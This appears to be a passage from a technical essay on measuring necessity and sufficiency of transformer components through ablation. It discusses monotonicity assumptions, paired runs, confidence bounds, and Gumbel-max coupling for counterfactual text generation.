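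Newer studies find close agreement between ablation methods in some models and large differences in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation across several grammatical tasks. The correlation was 0.988 to 0.999 for five models, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the five models, average activations are close to zero, so the two methods make almost the same change. Li and Subramani found correlations of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of neurons.

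Other comparisons showed much larger differences. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct cut accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points with counterfactual values and by 6.2 with means. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) isolated circuits by replacing everything else with values from a corrupted prompt. When it used means instead, accuracy on a task of completing Python documentation fell to 0.00 for circuits in two models, while a circuit in a third model still scored 0.92.

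A high correlation between two ablation methods' average drops is weaker evidence that they agree than it looks, at least for PN, because each can break 20 prompts in 100 but break different ones. It is also easy to overstate disagreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a result that was significant with resampling but not with zero or mean ablation, and warns that this alone does not show that the methods disagree. A direct comparison found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests.

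Researchers can at least check whether a replacement value is abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a normal distribution to each component's usual outputs and by default flags any replacement more than two units from the centre, after adjusting for how much each direction varies. This threshold seems too strict for high-dimensional outputs. If a head's output has 64 dimensions and is normally distributed, a typical natural output lies about eight units from the centre.

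### When the cause has more than two levels

A component can also be partly present. Researchers can multiply its output by a number, where 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. The table sorts 100 invented prompts by whether the model succeeds at each of these scales.

| Prompts | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | right | right | right |
| 10 | right | right | wrong |
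| 25 | wrong | right | right |
| 15 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 20 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Success rate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Changing the component's scale from 0 to 1 helps 40 prompts and harms none, so monotonicity holds. Changing it from 1 to 2 harms 25 and helps none. Changing it from 0 to 2 helps 25 but harms 10, so monotonicity fails. In that last case, accuracy rises by 0.15 while PNS is 0.25, and the monotonicity formula gives a PN of 0.27 instead of the true 25/55, or 0.45. A claim that a component is monotonic is therefore incomplete without the two scales being compared.

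Shu and colleagues give an invented example of the same pattern, involving support for students. Of the 300 students in each group, 200 pass an exam with no support, 289 with moderate support and 105 with intensive support.

Kawakami and colleagues define PN, PS and PNS for any two values of the cause and any threshold on the outcome. Their version of monotonicity requires that, for each choice of values and threshold, either nobody crosses the threshold upwards or nobody crosses it downwards. The direction can differ from one pair of values to the next. In the table, the pair 0 and 1 and the pair 1 and 2 satisfy this condition in opposite directions, while the pair 0 and 2 violates it.

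Kawakami and colleagues show that, for a continuous outcome with the same range of possible values at every level of the cause, their condition is equivalent to requiring that outcome curves not cross, though they may touch. If the outcome is a logit difference, each curve shows one prompt's logit difference at each scale, so a prompt with a larger logit difference than another at one scale cannot have a smaller one at a different scale. This seems a strong assumption for an attention head, which may matter greatly for one prompt and hardly at all for the next.

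Intermediate scales can reveal effects that are missed by comparing only the endpoints. For example, the 15 prompts in the fourth row count as always wrong if one compares only 0 and 2. Two papers on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts account for such effects. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats a part as fully unimportant for an input only if the output stays the same however far one ablates the part, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests random degrees of ablation as well as degrees chosen to do the most damage. Scales above 1 need more caution. Some published experiments multiply features by up to 15, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Success may fall at such strengths only because the scaling creates activations that the model never produces by itself.

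### When the outcome has more than two levels

Some tasks have graded answers, such as wrong, partly right and fully right. In *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary monotonicity does not determine PN in general for such outcomes. With three levels, there are nine combinations of outcome with and without the cause. Their shares must add up to 1, so eight are unknown, and the averages give only four equations. Monotonicity sets three shares to zero, which leaves five unknowns. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the cause never raises the outcome by more than one level, which leaves four unknowns, as many as there are equations.

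This assumption would mean that adding a component never turns a wrong answer directly into a fully right one, though one might hope an important head would do that. Data can refute the assumption but not confirm it.

Their example, a job-training programme with three levels of income, shows which questions need the extra one-level assumption. Among trained workers with high incomes, the probability that training was necessary for the high income is 0.17 under monotonicity and between 0.17 and 0.88 without it. Monotonicity is enough here because the question only distinguishes high income from anything lower. It is not enough to determine the probability that these workers would have had no income at all without training. Monotonicity puts that probability between 0 and 0.17, and the one-level assumption makes it 0.

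Shu and colleagues drop monotonicity and combine experimental and observational data to give bounds for causes and outcomes with any number of values. They prove that the bounds are valid in general, but they checked only variables with three or four values to confirm that the bounds are as narrow as possible. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends PN to continuous outcomes.

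### What counts as success

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer and a measure of success. Changing the rule can turn every helped prompt into a harmed one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the examples in a prompt add 1 to every sum and the model should continue the pattern. Under all three ablation methods in the paper, ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary sums to 100%. If the off-by-one answer counts as correct, p0 is 0 and no prompt is harmed. If the ordinary sum counts instead, p0 is 1, no prompt is helped, and every prompt that the intact model gets wrong is harmed.

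Some studies count the intact model's own output as correct. Li and Janson measure loss this way, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* measures how far an ablation moves the model's next-token probabilities from their original values. Under this definition the intact model is correct on every prompt, so p1 is 1 and there can be no harmed prompts. This is a sensible way to measure a component's effect on the output, but it cannot show whether the component causes mistakes.

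Tasks with few possible answers have the opposite problem. Suppose a model judges whether logical expressions are true or false and gets 60 of 100 right, with its 40 errors split evenly between the two answers. If ablating a component makes the model answer "true" every time, this corrects the 20 errors where it had answered "false". All 20 prompts count as harmed by the component, though the ablated model no longer evaluates the expressions.

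When the measure is a logit difference, a researcher has to choose a threshold that separates success from failure. The following prompts are invented.

| Prompt | Logit difference, absent | Logit difference, present | Threshold 0 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | Helped | Always wrong |
| B | 5 | 3 | Always right | Harmed |
| C | 1 | 6 | Always right | Helped |

No prompt is harmed at a threshold of 0, but adding the component lowers the logit difference on prompt B, which counts as harmed at a threshold of 4. If adding the component never lowers the logit difference, no prompt is harmed at any threshold, because a harmed prompt is one whose logit difference is at or above the threshold without the component and below it with the component. Researchers who have the logit differences should therefore check them directly, since finding no harmed prompts at one threshold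 is a much weaker result.

None of this automatically carries over to top-token accuracy, which counts a success only when the correct token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. A logit difference usually compares the correct token with just one wrong answer. Suppose that, without a head, the scores are 10 for "Mary", 9 for "John" and 8 for "the". With the head, they are 12, 8 and 13. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rises from 1 to 4, but the model's top token changes from "Mary" to "the", so the head harms this prompt.

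The size of the comparison set matters for the same reason. Li and Subramani count a success only if the correct token is the most likely in the whole vocabulary, whereas the sports test that Miller and colleagues used compares only the three sports. A component that makes the model more likely to output "the" could harm some prompts under the first rule but none under the second. A researcher can rule out harmed prompts for top-token accuracy by measuring the correct token's lead over its strongest rival in each run, even if the rival changes, and checking that adding the component never reduces this lead.

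## Running every prompt with and without the component

Once a researcher has chosen a replacement value and a rule for success, running the model twice on a prompt gives both Y1 and Y0. A forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into next-token scores, doesn't change the model's weights, so both runs can start from exactly the same state. This isn't possible in medicine, because a patient who takes a drug in January and goes without it in February is in a different state the second time, perhaps because of the first dose.

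### Why a network differs from a patient

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) explains that, for patients, several causal models can agree on every experimental average and still imply different values of the probability of necessity (PN). Assumptions such as monotonicity would settle the value, and the paper describes them as plausible but untestable.

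Running a network on the same prompt with and without a component gives both outcomes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small feedforward network as a causal model whose only outside input is the data it receives. The input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output, so the only randomness comes from the choice of inputs and interventions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on self-repair in language models, likewise treats a transformer's computational graph as its causal graph.

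Each prompt therefore has one value of Y1 and one value of Y0, and a researcher can compute both. Counting the prompts of each kind then gives PN, PS and PNS. It also gives the harmed share, which monotonicity would otherwise set to zero, so the assumption has no work left to do. This requires a fixed replacement value and a deterministic answer, such as the model's top token. (If the model samples its answers at random, one pair of runs doesn't settle which kind of prompt it is.)

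Some writing on interpretability applies the medical limitation to networks. *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a documentation page for a set of circuit tests, treats ablation like a medical treatment and says that nobody directly observes a prompt's outcome in both conditions. Yet its estimator uses both outcomes for every prompt, subtracting the logit difference with the component ablated from the logit difference with it active. This gives the component's effect on each prompt, and the estimator then averages these effects.

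Researchers have previously measured necessity by re-running models, but for inputs rather than components. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) changes one input feature of a classifier and defines the feature's necessity as the fraction of changes that alter the output. For sufficiency, it holds the feature fixed and varies all the others. This sufficiency test resembles checking whether a head produces the answer against many backgrounds, whereas PS depends on what happens when the head is restored to one particular background.

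### Filling in the table

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the prompts, the correct answers and the success rule before looking at any ablation results.
2. Choose the replacement value and save it. With resample ablation, record which prompt supplied the value for each test prompt.
3. Run the intact model and the ablated model on every prompt, with all other settings the same.
4. Count the helped, harmed, always-right and always-wrong prompts.
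5. Calculate PN, PS, PNS and the harmed share.
6. Add intervals if the prompts are a sample from a larger population.

Two quick checks are worth adding to the third step. Pasting the component's own output back into the run should leave every answer unchanged, and running the intact model twice should give the same answer both times. Some hardware adds numbers in a different order from run to run, and the resulting rounding differences can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. The component may then appear to have helped or harmed the answer to a prompt when it had no effect.

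The component with success rates of 0.80 and 0.60 had a harmed share between 0 and 0.20. Suppose paired runs on its 100 prompts give these counts.

| | Right when absent | Wrong when absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when present | 50 always right | 30 helped | 80 |
| Wrong when present | 10 harmed | 10 always wrong | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With the four inner cells filled in, the scores follow by division.

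| Quantity | Counted | Monotonicity formula | 95% interval for the counted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| PN | 30/80 = 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| PS | 30/40 = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| Harmed share | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0 (assumed) | 0.06 to 0.17 |

All three formulas have the right denominator. Their numerator should be the number of prompts helped, which is 30, but it is the number helped minus the number harmed, which is 20, so each formula gives two thirds of the counted score.

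Step 1 should keep the prompts that the intact model gets wrong. Patching studies often drop them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), for example, keeps only test examples that the model initially answers correctly, so that each clean run is a valid point of comparison. In the table above, the same filter would delete the second row, which contains the harmed prompts. PN would stay at 0.375 because it uses only the first row, but PNS would rise from 0.30 to 0.375 and PS from 0.75 to 1.

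### Sampling error

The scores are exact for these 100 prompts. We need confidence intervals only to draw conclusions about a larger population, such as all the prompts that a generator could have produced. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions. PS has the widest interval because it is calculated from only the 40 prompts on which the ablated model fails.

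Wilson's method assumes that the prompts are independent draws. Many interpretability datasets fill a few sentence templates with different names, and a head that fails on one sentence may well fail on every sentence from the same template. A hundred prompts from ten templates can then provide much less information than a hundred independent prompts. One remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single prompts when estimating the error. Joshi and colleagues similarly resample whole papers in a survey of claims in interpretability papers, because claims from the same paper tend to be alike.

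The usual significance test for a paired table is McNemar's test. It ignores the always-right and always-wrong prompts and asks whether the others split evenly between helped and harmed. The statistic is

(helped − harmed)² / (helped + harmed) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10,

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. An accuracy drop of this size would rarely arise by chance if the component helped and harmed equally often.

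Monotonicity requires that the component harm no prompts, but McNemar's test only checks whether the number helped differs from the number harmed. A significant result is therefore not evidence of monotonicity. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the statistic would be 1,000 and the p-value would be tiny, yet the component would still harm a tenth of the prompts. The test can also miss large effects. If a head helped 20 prompts out of 100 and harmed 20, the statistic would be zero, even though the head changed the outcome on 40 of them.

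Refuting monotonicity requires no significance test, since a single harmed prompt is enough, provided that it survives the two checks. Supporting it is harder. If the true harmed share is h, the chance of finding no harmed prompts among n independent ones is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for h gives a 95% upper limit of

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of 100 prompts is harmed, the true share could still be almost 3%. The example commands in *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE* use 40 prompts, for which the limit is about 7%. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 prompts.

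A small harmed share may not matter much in practice. Suppose a component with rates of 0.80 and 0.60 shows no harmed prompts in 100, and someone later applies the monotonicity formulas to new averages from the same source. If 3% of prompts are actually harmed, the formulas understate PNS by 0.03, PN by about 0.04 and PS by about 0.08. No sample can show that the harmed share is exactly zero, but this is a problem only for someone who needs it to be.

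The overall limit can also make a weak test look strong. The component can harm only prompts that the intact model gets wrong. If the model gets 95 of 100 prompts right, only the other five could reveal harm. Finding no harm in those five leaves an upper limit of 45% on the share of the model's failures that the component causes. A prompt set for testing monotonicity therefore needs many failures.

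### The objection that counterfactuals need a structural model

Joshi and colleagues doubt claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an intervention that nobody observed, calling them "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They accept that a claim of necessity concerns a specific input, and say that it requires a structural model specifying what is held fixed. They list six recurring overstatements, one of which is calling a component "necessary" based on an ablation.

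A survey by Joshi and colleagues suggests that overstatement is common. Of 185 scored claims from 50 papers, 53.5% used wording that a reader could take to mean more than the method had established. Language models did most of the rating and agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues give a range of 47% to 54%, depending on how one treats conventional phrases.

In an appendix, they use Pearl's three steps to explain what a counterfactual requires. For example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if the activation at layer 5 had been the one from "The Colosseum is in".

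- Abduction: work out which hidden factors explain the run that actually happened.
- Action: set the layer-5 activation to its Colosseum value.
- Prediction: recompute the output with the hidden factors unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues say that standard activation patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction.

Abduction is the difficult step with a patient, because it involves inferring genes, habits and much else from a single outcome. In a deterministic transformer, the prompt and the weights determine the whole run, and the researcher has both, so there is nothing left to infer. Prediction consists of running the rest of the forward pass. A paired run therefore completes all three steps, and the intervention is no longer unobserved, because the researcher has performed it.

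Other parts of the appendices are consistent with this reply. Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual output as the one an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed, which describes an ablated run on the same prompt. When rating methods, they place ablation on the interventional rung of Pearl's hierarchy, but they place patching on the counterfactual rung when the claim concerns a single prompt. They also list the question of when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers as open. The three steps suggest that it does whenever the run is deterministic and the researcher knows the prompt, the weights and the replacement value.

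The objection applies to inferring PN from average effects, but it is much weaker when PN comes from a paired table. It also applies if "necessary" is meant in a stronger sense. The rating scheme's example of a necessity test is a finding that no alternative achieves the same behaviour, which PN does not establish. If two heads carry out successive steps of one computation, the same 30 prompts can depend on both, and each head can have a PN of 0.375.

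### What to hold fixed inside the network

The prompt and the weights are easy to hold fixed. A researcher can either let the components downstream of the ablated one respond to the ablation or freeze them at their original outputs.

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, a paper from outside interpretability, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) score causes by simulating what would happen with and without each one in a probabilistic causal model. They too drop monotonicity, because the simulation computes both outcomes. But they need a complete set of equations linking the variables and a distribution for the random noise. When they learn these from data, many mechanisms may fit equally well and can give different scores. Urbaniak and colleagues average over the mechanisms, weighting each by its plausibility given the data, and add that a sceptical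 reader can treat the spread of scores as a sensitivity analysis.

A researcher studying a transformer is in a stronger position, because the equations are the network's own code and weights rather than a fitted model that might be wrong. But the researcher still has to choose what to hold fixed, as one of the paper's examples shows.

In that example, a bank checks the credit of 20% of female applicants and 90% of male applicants, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It approves 90% of the women who pass the check and 5% of the men who fail it. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Improving her credit would have got her the loan with probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and changing her gender with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Her credit therefore has a higher PN than her gender, even though the bank most likely never looked at her credit. Gender's PN is lower because changing her gender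 also leads to a credit check, which she would fail. When Urbaniak and colleagues hold some of the intermediate variables at their actual values, such as the fact that Alice failed no check, gender ranks above credit.

Backup heads create the same situation in a transformer. Suppose that, on 10 of the 50 always-right prompts, the ablated model succeeds only because a later head takes over. Freezing that head at its original output would turn these 10 prompts into helped ones. If nothing else changed, PN would rise from 30/80 (0.375) to 40/80 (0.50). Both figures are correct. The first is based on what this model would have done without the component, which is what Y0 has meant so far. The second measures how much the model was relying on the component before anything compensated for its loss.

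Urbaniak and colleagues average over many sets of frozen variables, using weights the analyst chooses, instead of picking a single set. The average can be hard to interpret. They apply it to a standard puzzle in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties his canteen. In the version where the poison kills him, the poisoner scores 1 for the most favourable set of frozen variables but 1/3 on average. For a transformer component, it seems clearer to report PN with the rest of the network free to respond, and to report any frozen version separately.

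### What the network's equations leave open

Paired runs show exactly what happens when one vector replaces another, but no amount of computing can settle whether the replacement amounts to the component's absence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a control intervention that patches unrelated states, which provides a partial check. In the running example, one could replace the output of a head that has no known part in the task. If that also produced about 10 harmed prompts, the 10 harmed by replacing the component's output would probably be a by-product of disturbing the network.

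Claims about concepts need more evidence than claims about activations. A researcher may label a feature "honesty" because it separates honest answers from dishonest ones in a set of examples. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest answers are also the formal ones, the label "formality" fits the feature equally well. A paired table for the feature gives a correct PN for that direction in activation space under either label. Showing that honesty was necessary for the model's answers would also require examples in which honesty and formality vary separately.

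The scores may not carry over to other prompts. The intervals account for chance in drawing these 100 prompts from their source, but not for differences between sources. A component that harms none of 300 short prompts might still harm a tenth of long ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* also advises testing on families of prompts not used in the original analysis. For the harmed share, this requires a separate table for each family, since a pooled table can hide a family with many harmed prompts among others that have none.

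## Estimating the scores when runs cannot be paired or outputs are random

Paired runs give both outcomes for every prompt, but sometimes a researcher has only the two success rates. There are three common reasons:

- A paper reports average accuracy with and without a component but leaves out the results for single prompts.
- The intact model and the ablated model answered different prompts.
- The model samples its tokens at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always outputs its top token.

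Anyone with the model can rerun it to fix missing results or mismatched prompts, but rerunning doesn't remove the randomness of sampling, so a new draw can change the answer even when the component has no effect.

Resample ablation also involves chance, but the researcher draws the replacement values and can record and reuse them. The intact model's answer doesn't depend on the draw, so the outcomes with and without ablation are both known for each draw. If the intact model gets a prompt right and 12 of 20 replacement values make it fail, the prompt counts as 0.6 helped and 0.4 always right.

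### Testing monotonicity from averages

Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Monotonicity*, turn Tian and Pearl's bounds on PNS into bounds on the harmed share, which equals PNS minus the accuracy drop. As before, s is the success rate when nobody intervenes, x means that the cause is naturally present, and y means success. Then

- harmed ≥ max(0, p0 − p1, s − p1, p0 − s)
- harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1, P(x, y′) + P(x′, y), p0 − p1 + P(x, y) + P(x′, y′))

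A lower limit on harm that is above zero refutes monotonicity. This happens when Pearl's condition p1 ≥ s ≥ p0 fails, and the limit also gives the minimum amount of harm. In one of Mueller and Pearl's invented examples, 58% of patients in a trial recover with an antidepressant (p1) and 47% without it (p0), while only 38% recover outside the trial (s). The drug looks mildly useful, but p0 − s is 0.09, so at least 9% of patients would recover only without it.

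An upper limit of zero confirms monotonicity. For this, at least one of four conditions must hold:

- p0 = 0.
- p1 = 1.
- Outside the experiment, every case with the cause succeeds and every case without it fails.
- p1 − p0 = P(x, y) + P(x′, y′).

Mueller and Pearl give an example of the last condition, which is the least obvious. In it, 55% of patients choose a drug and 40% of them recover, compared with 60% of those who go without. The right-hand side is therefore 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40. The trial gives recovery rates of 0.67 with the drug and 0.27 without it, which also differ by 0.40. These figures are possible only if everyone who took the drug would have stayed ill without it, and everyone who went without it would have recovered with it. The drug therefore harms nobody. But the equality has to be exact, and sampling error would keep any real study from establishing it. Mueller and Pearl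 also say that such equalities are rare.

Both tests are much less useful for attention heads and MLP layers, which are always present in an unmodified model. The success rate without intervention then equals the success rate with the component present, so s = p1. The condition p1 ≥ s ≥ p0 reduces to p1 ≥ p0, which only requires that the accuracy drop not be negative. In the confirming test, the third condition becomes p1 = 1 and the fourth becomes p0 = 0 because x′ never occurs, so observing the unmodified model adds no information beyond the two experimental rates.

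### Putting a limit on the harm

Researchers who can't assume zero harm may still be able to limit it. If at most a share e of prompts is harmed, Mueller and Pearl's bound is

p1 − p0 ≤ PNS ≤ p1 − p0 + e.

The ranges for PN and PS follow by division, as before, and the general upper bounds on PNS still apply wherever they are lower.

Mueller and Pearl illustrate this with a drug for which p1 is 0.55 and p0 is 0.46. Experimental and observational data together put PNS between 0.3275 and 0.5275. If the drug's chemistry limits harm to 24% of patients, the upper end falls to 0.33. The range becomes this narrow because the data already imply that the drug harms at least 23.75% of patients.

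The limit e has to come from data other than the rates that produced the bounds, because a value calculated from those rates would only reproduce Tian and Pearl's range. For a transformer component, one possible source is a small set of paired runs. Suppose a paper reports rates of 0.80 and 0.60, and someone who has the model then runs 300 prompts from the same source in both states and finds none harmed. The 95% upper limit on the harmed share is about 1%, which narrows the range for PNS from 0.20–0.40 to 0.20–0.21, with the same 95% confidence. The paired runs must use the paper's ablation method and success rule.

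### Bounds for each prompt

When outputs are sampled, a prompt has a probability of success in each state. If the answer is a single token, one forward pass gives this probability exactly. "Helped" and "harmed" now describe a prompt together with a pair of random draws, one for each state.

Suppose prompt A succeeds with probability 0.9 when a component is present and 0.3 when it is absent, while prompt B succeeds with probability 0.4 when the component is present and 0.7 when it is absent. The table gives the general bounds for each prompt, their average and, for comparison, the bounds from the pooled rates.

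| | Present | Absent | PNS | Harmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Prompt B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Average of the prompts' bounds | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Bounds from pooled rates | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.35 |

The component lowers prompt B's chance of success by 0.3, so it must harm at least 30% of the draws on that prompt, or 15% overall. The pooled rates are compatible with no harm because the gain on prompt A offsets this loss. Computing the bounds per prompt doubles the lower limit for PN from 0.23 to 0.46 and for PS from 0.30 to 0.60. The monotonicity formula would put PNS at 0.15, which the per-prompt bounds rule out.

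This refines the earlier grouping by prompt length so that every prompt is its own group. Averaging the prompts' bounds can never give a wider range than pooling the prompts. The upper end stays at 0.50 here because 1 − p0 is smaller than p1 on both prompts. If p1 had been smaller on one of them, the upper end would have fallen too.

For a single prompt, the width of the range for PNS is the smallest of p1, p0, 1 − p1 and 1 − p0. A prompt therefore adds little uncertainty if the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails in at least one of the two states. Low temperatures produce many such prompts, and at zero temperature the width is zero for every prompt.

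Longer answers are harder, because the researcher usually has to estimate each probability by sampling. Sampling error then biases each prompt's lower bound upwards, as it does with bounds for groups. If the model succeeds on a prompt half the time and the component has no effect, the estimated lower bounds for PNS and the harmed share each average about 0.09 with 10 samples in each state. Averaging over thousands of prompts doesn't remove this bias, but taking 1,000 samples per state reduces it to about 0.009.

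### Linking the random draws

To get one value instead of a range, a researcher has to specify a coupling, which is a rule for how the random draws in the two runs relate to each other. In one simple coupling, the researcher draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, uses it in both runs, and counts a run as a success if U is at or below that run's probability of success.

On prompt A, both runs succeed if U is at most 0.3, only the run with the component succeeds if U is between 0.3 and 0.9, and both fail if U is above 0.9, so the component never causes a failure. On prompt B, the component causes a failure if U is between 0.4 and 0.7 and never causes a success. Using the same U for both runs therefore ensures that the component never helps at some values of U and hurts at others on the same prompt, whatever it does inside the network. But it helps on A and hurts on B, so the prompt set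 as a whole violates monotonicity.

The two runs could instead use independent draws, or the second run could use 1 − U in place of U, without changing the success probabilities.

| Coupling | PNS | Harmed share | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared U | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Independent draws | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| U and 1 − U | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The shared draw gives the lower end of the per-prompt range, and the opposed draws give the upper end.

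Haugh and Singal (2024), in *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino*, compare the same three rules, which they call comonotonic, independent and counter-monotonic. Their casino secretly switches between a fair die and a loaded one, and a court wants to know how much of its winnings came from cheating. Everyone knows the probabilities for both dice, but the answer also depends on how a roll of the loaded die relates to what the fair die would have rolled. Haugh and Singal note that a programmer simulating the casino could use one uniform draw for whichever die is in play. This is harmless in a simulation, where only one die is rolled at a time, but in a counterfactual calculation it is an assumption about how the two rolls are related. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) states that sampling with a shared draw "will naturally enforce pathwise monotonicity",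 meaning monotonicity for each realisation of the random noise.

Sharing random draws can also make the estimate of the accuracy drop more precise. This use requires no such assumption, because the drop is the same under every coupling. For prompts A and B, sharing U instead of drawing independently cuts the sampling variance of the estimated drop by 40%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared draws to compare different models and finds that they can reduce the number of samples needed for a reliable comparison on benchmarks.

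### Gumbel-max sampling for many tokens

A language model samples from many thousands of tokens, not just two outcomes, success and failure. A shared uniform draw still works if each token is assigned an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals its probability. However, the result then depends on the order of the intervals, which is arbitrary.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, by Oberst and Sontag, gives an example in which an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Suppose outcome 2 occurred before the intervention. After it, the same random draw gives outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if 3 and 4 are swapped. The switch to outcome 3 is odd because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

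Oberst and Sontag rule out such switches with a condition they call counterfactual stability. An observed outcome i can change to j in the counterfactual only if the intervention multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. In the example, the factors for outcomes 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so outcome 2 may change to 4 but not to 3. They prove that with only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity in the direction of the average effect.

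The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each token, the sampler draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise g = −log(−log u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then outputs the token with the highest value of

log(probability) + g.

This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. A researcher couples two runs by reusing the same noise values in both. The second run can then select a different token only if that token's log-probability has risen relative to that of the token selected in the first run.

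Counterfactual stability for tokens doesn't guarantee monotonicity for right and wrong answers. Suppose that "Mary" is correct, and that the model divides its probability evenly between "Mary" and "John" with a head, and between "Mary" and "the" without it. The success probability is 0.5 in both states, so one shared draw for success or failure would give no helped or harmed cases. The Gumbel-max coupling is counterfactually stable, but it compares the noise value for "Mary" with that of a different token in each state. All six orders of the three noise values are equally likely. If "the" has the highest value and "John" the lowest, the model chooses "Mary" only with the head. In the reverse order, it chooses "Mary" only without the head. The head therefore helps in a sixth of the draws and harms in another sixth.

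### Counterfactual text from language models

Two groups independently applied Gumbel-max to language models in 2024. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) change a model's input text. They save the state of the random number generator at each step so that they can recreate the same noise after the change. In one example, they rename the heroine of a generated story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. The new story follows the original nearly word for word at first, but it ends with a reunion with a lost lover instead of in regret.

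Across 4,000 outputs from each of two models with about eight billion parameters, reusing the noise gave text closer to the original than fresh sampling did. Chatzi and colleagues warn that stability is no longer guaranteed when the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as most deployed samplers do. The cut-off may exclude a token from the original run but admit it in the new one, where it can be chosen even if its relative probability has fallen.

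Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, come closer to the case of a component, because they change the network itself. They also handle text whose original noise nobody recorded. At each position, they reconstruct noise that could have produced the observed token:

1. Draw a winning score for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution whose location is the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits (the model's raw token scores).
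2. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution located at that token's logit, keeping only values below the winning score.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its score to get the noise.

The altered model then adds this noise to its own logits and outputs the token with the highest total. For an ablation, the altered model would be the one without the component.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre, and generated a counterfactual version of each. Of these versions, 54.6% gave the location as Rome and 45.4% still gave it as Paris. If we treat the unedited weights as the cause and "Paris" as the outcome, the probability of necessity is about 0.55. A different coupling of the same two models could give a different figure.

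The edit also changed text unrelated to the Louvre. On continuations of Wikipedia sentences, it altered roughly 10% to 15% of the text by edit distance, even though it was one of the most precise interventions Ravfogel and colleagues tested. They explain that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly. This weakens the case for any coupling by position in long answers, because once the two texts have diverged, the noise at the fortieth token affects two unrelated choices.

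### Why this monotonicity is a convention

If a researcher uses the same uniform draw U for the runs with and without the component, the component will never help in some draws and harm in others on the same prompt. If the researcher instead uses U for one run and 1 − U for the other, it will do both on every prompt whose success probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, even though the network and its token probabilities have not changed. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone cannot distinguish Gumbel-max from any other mechanism with the same probabilities.

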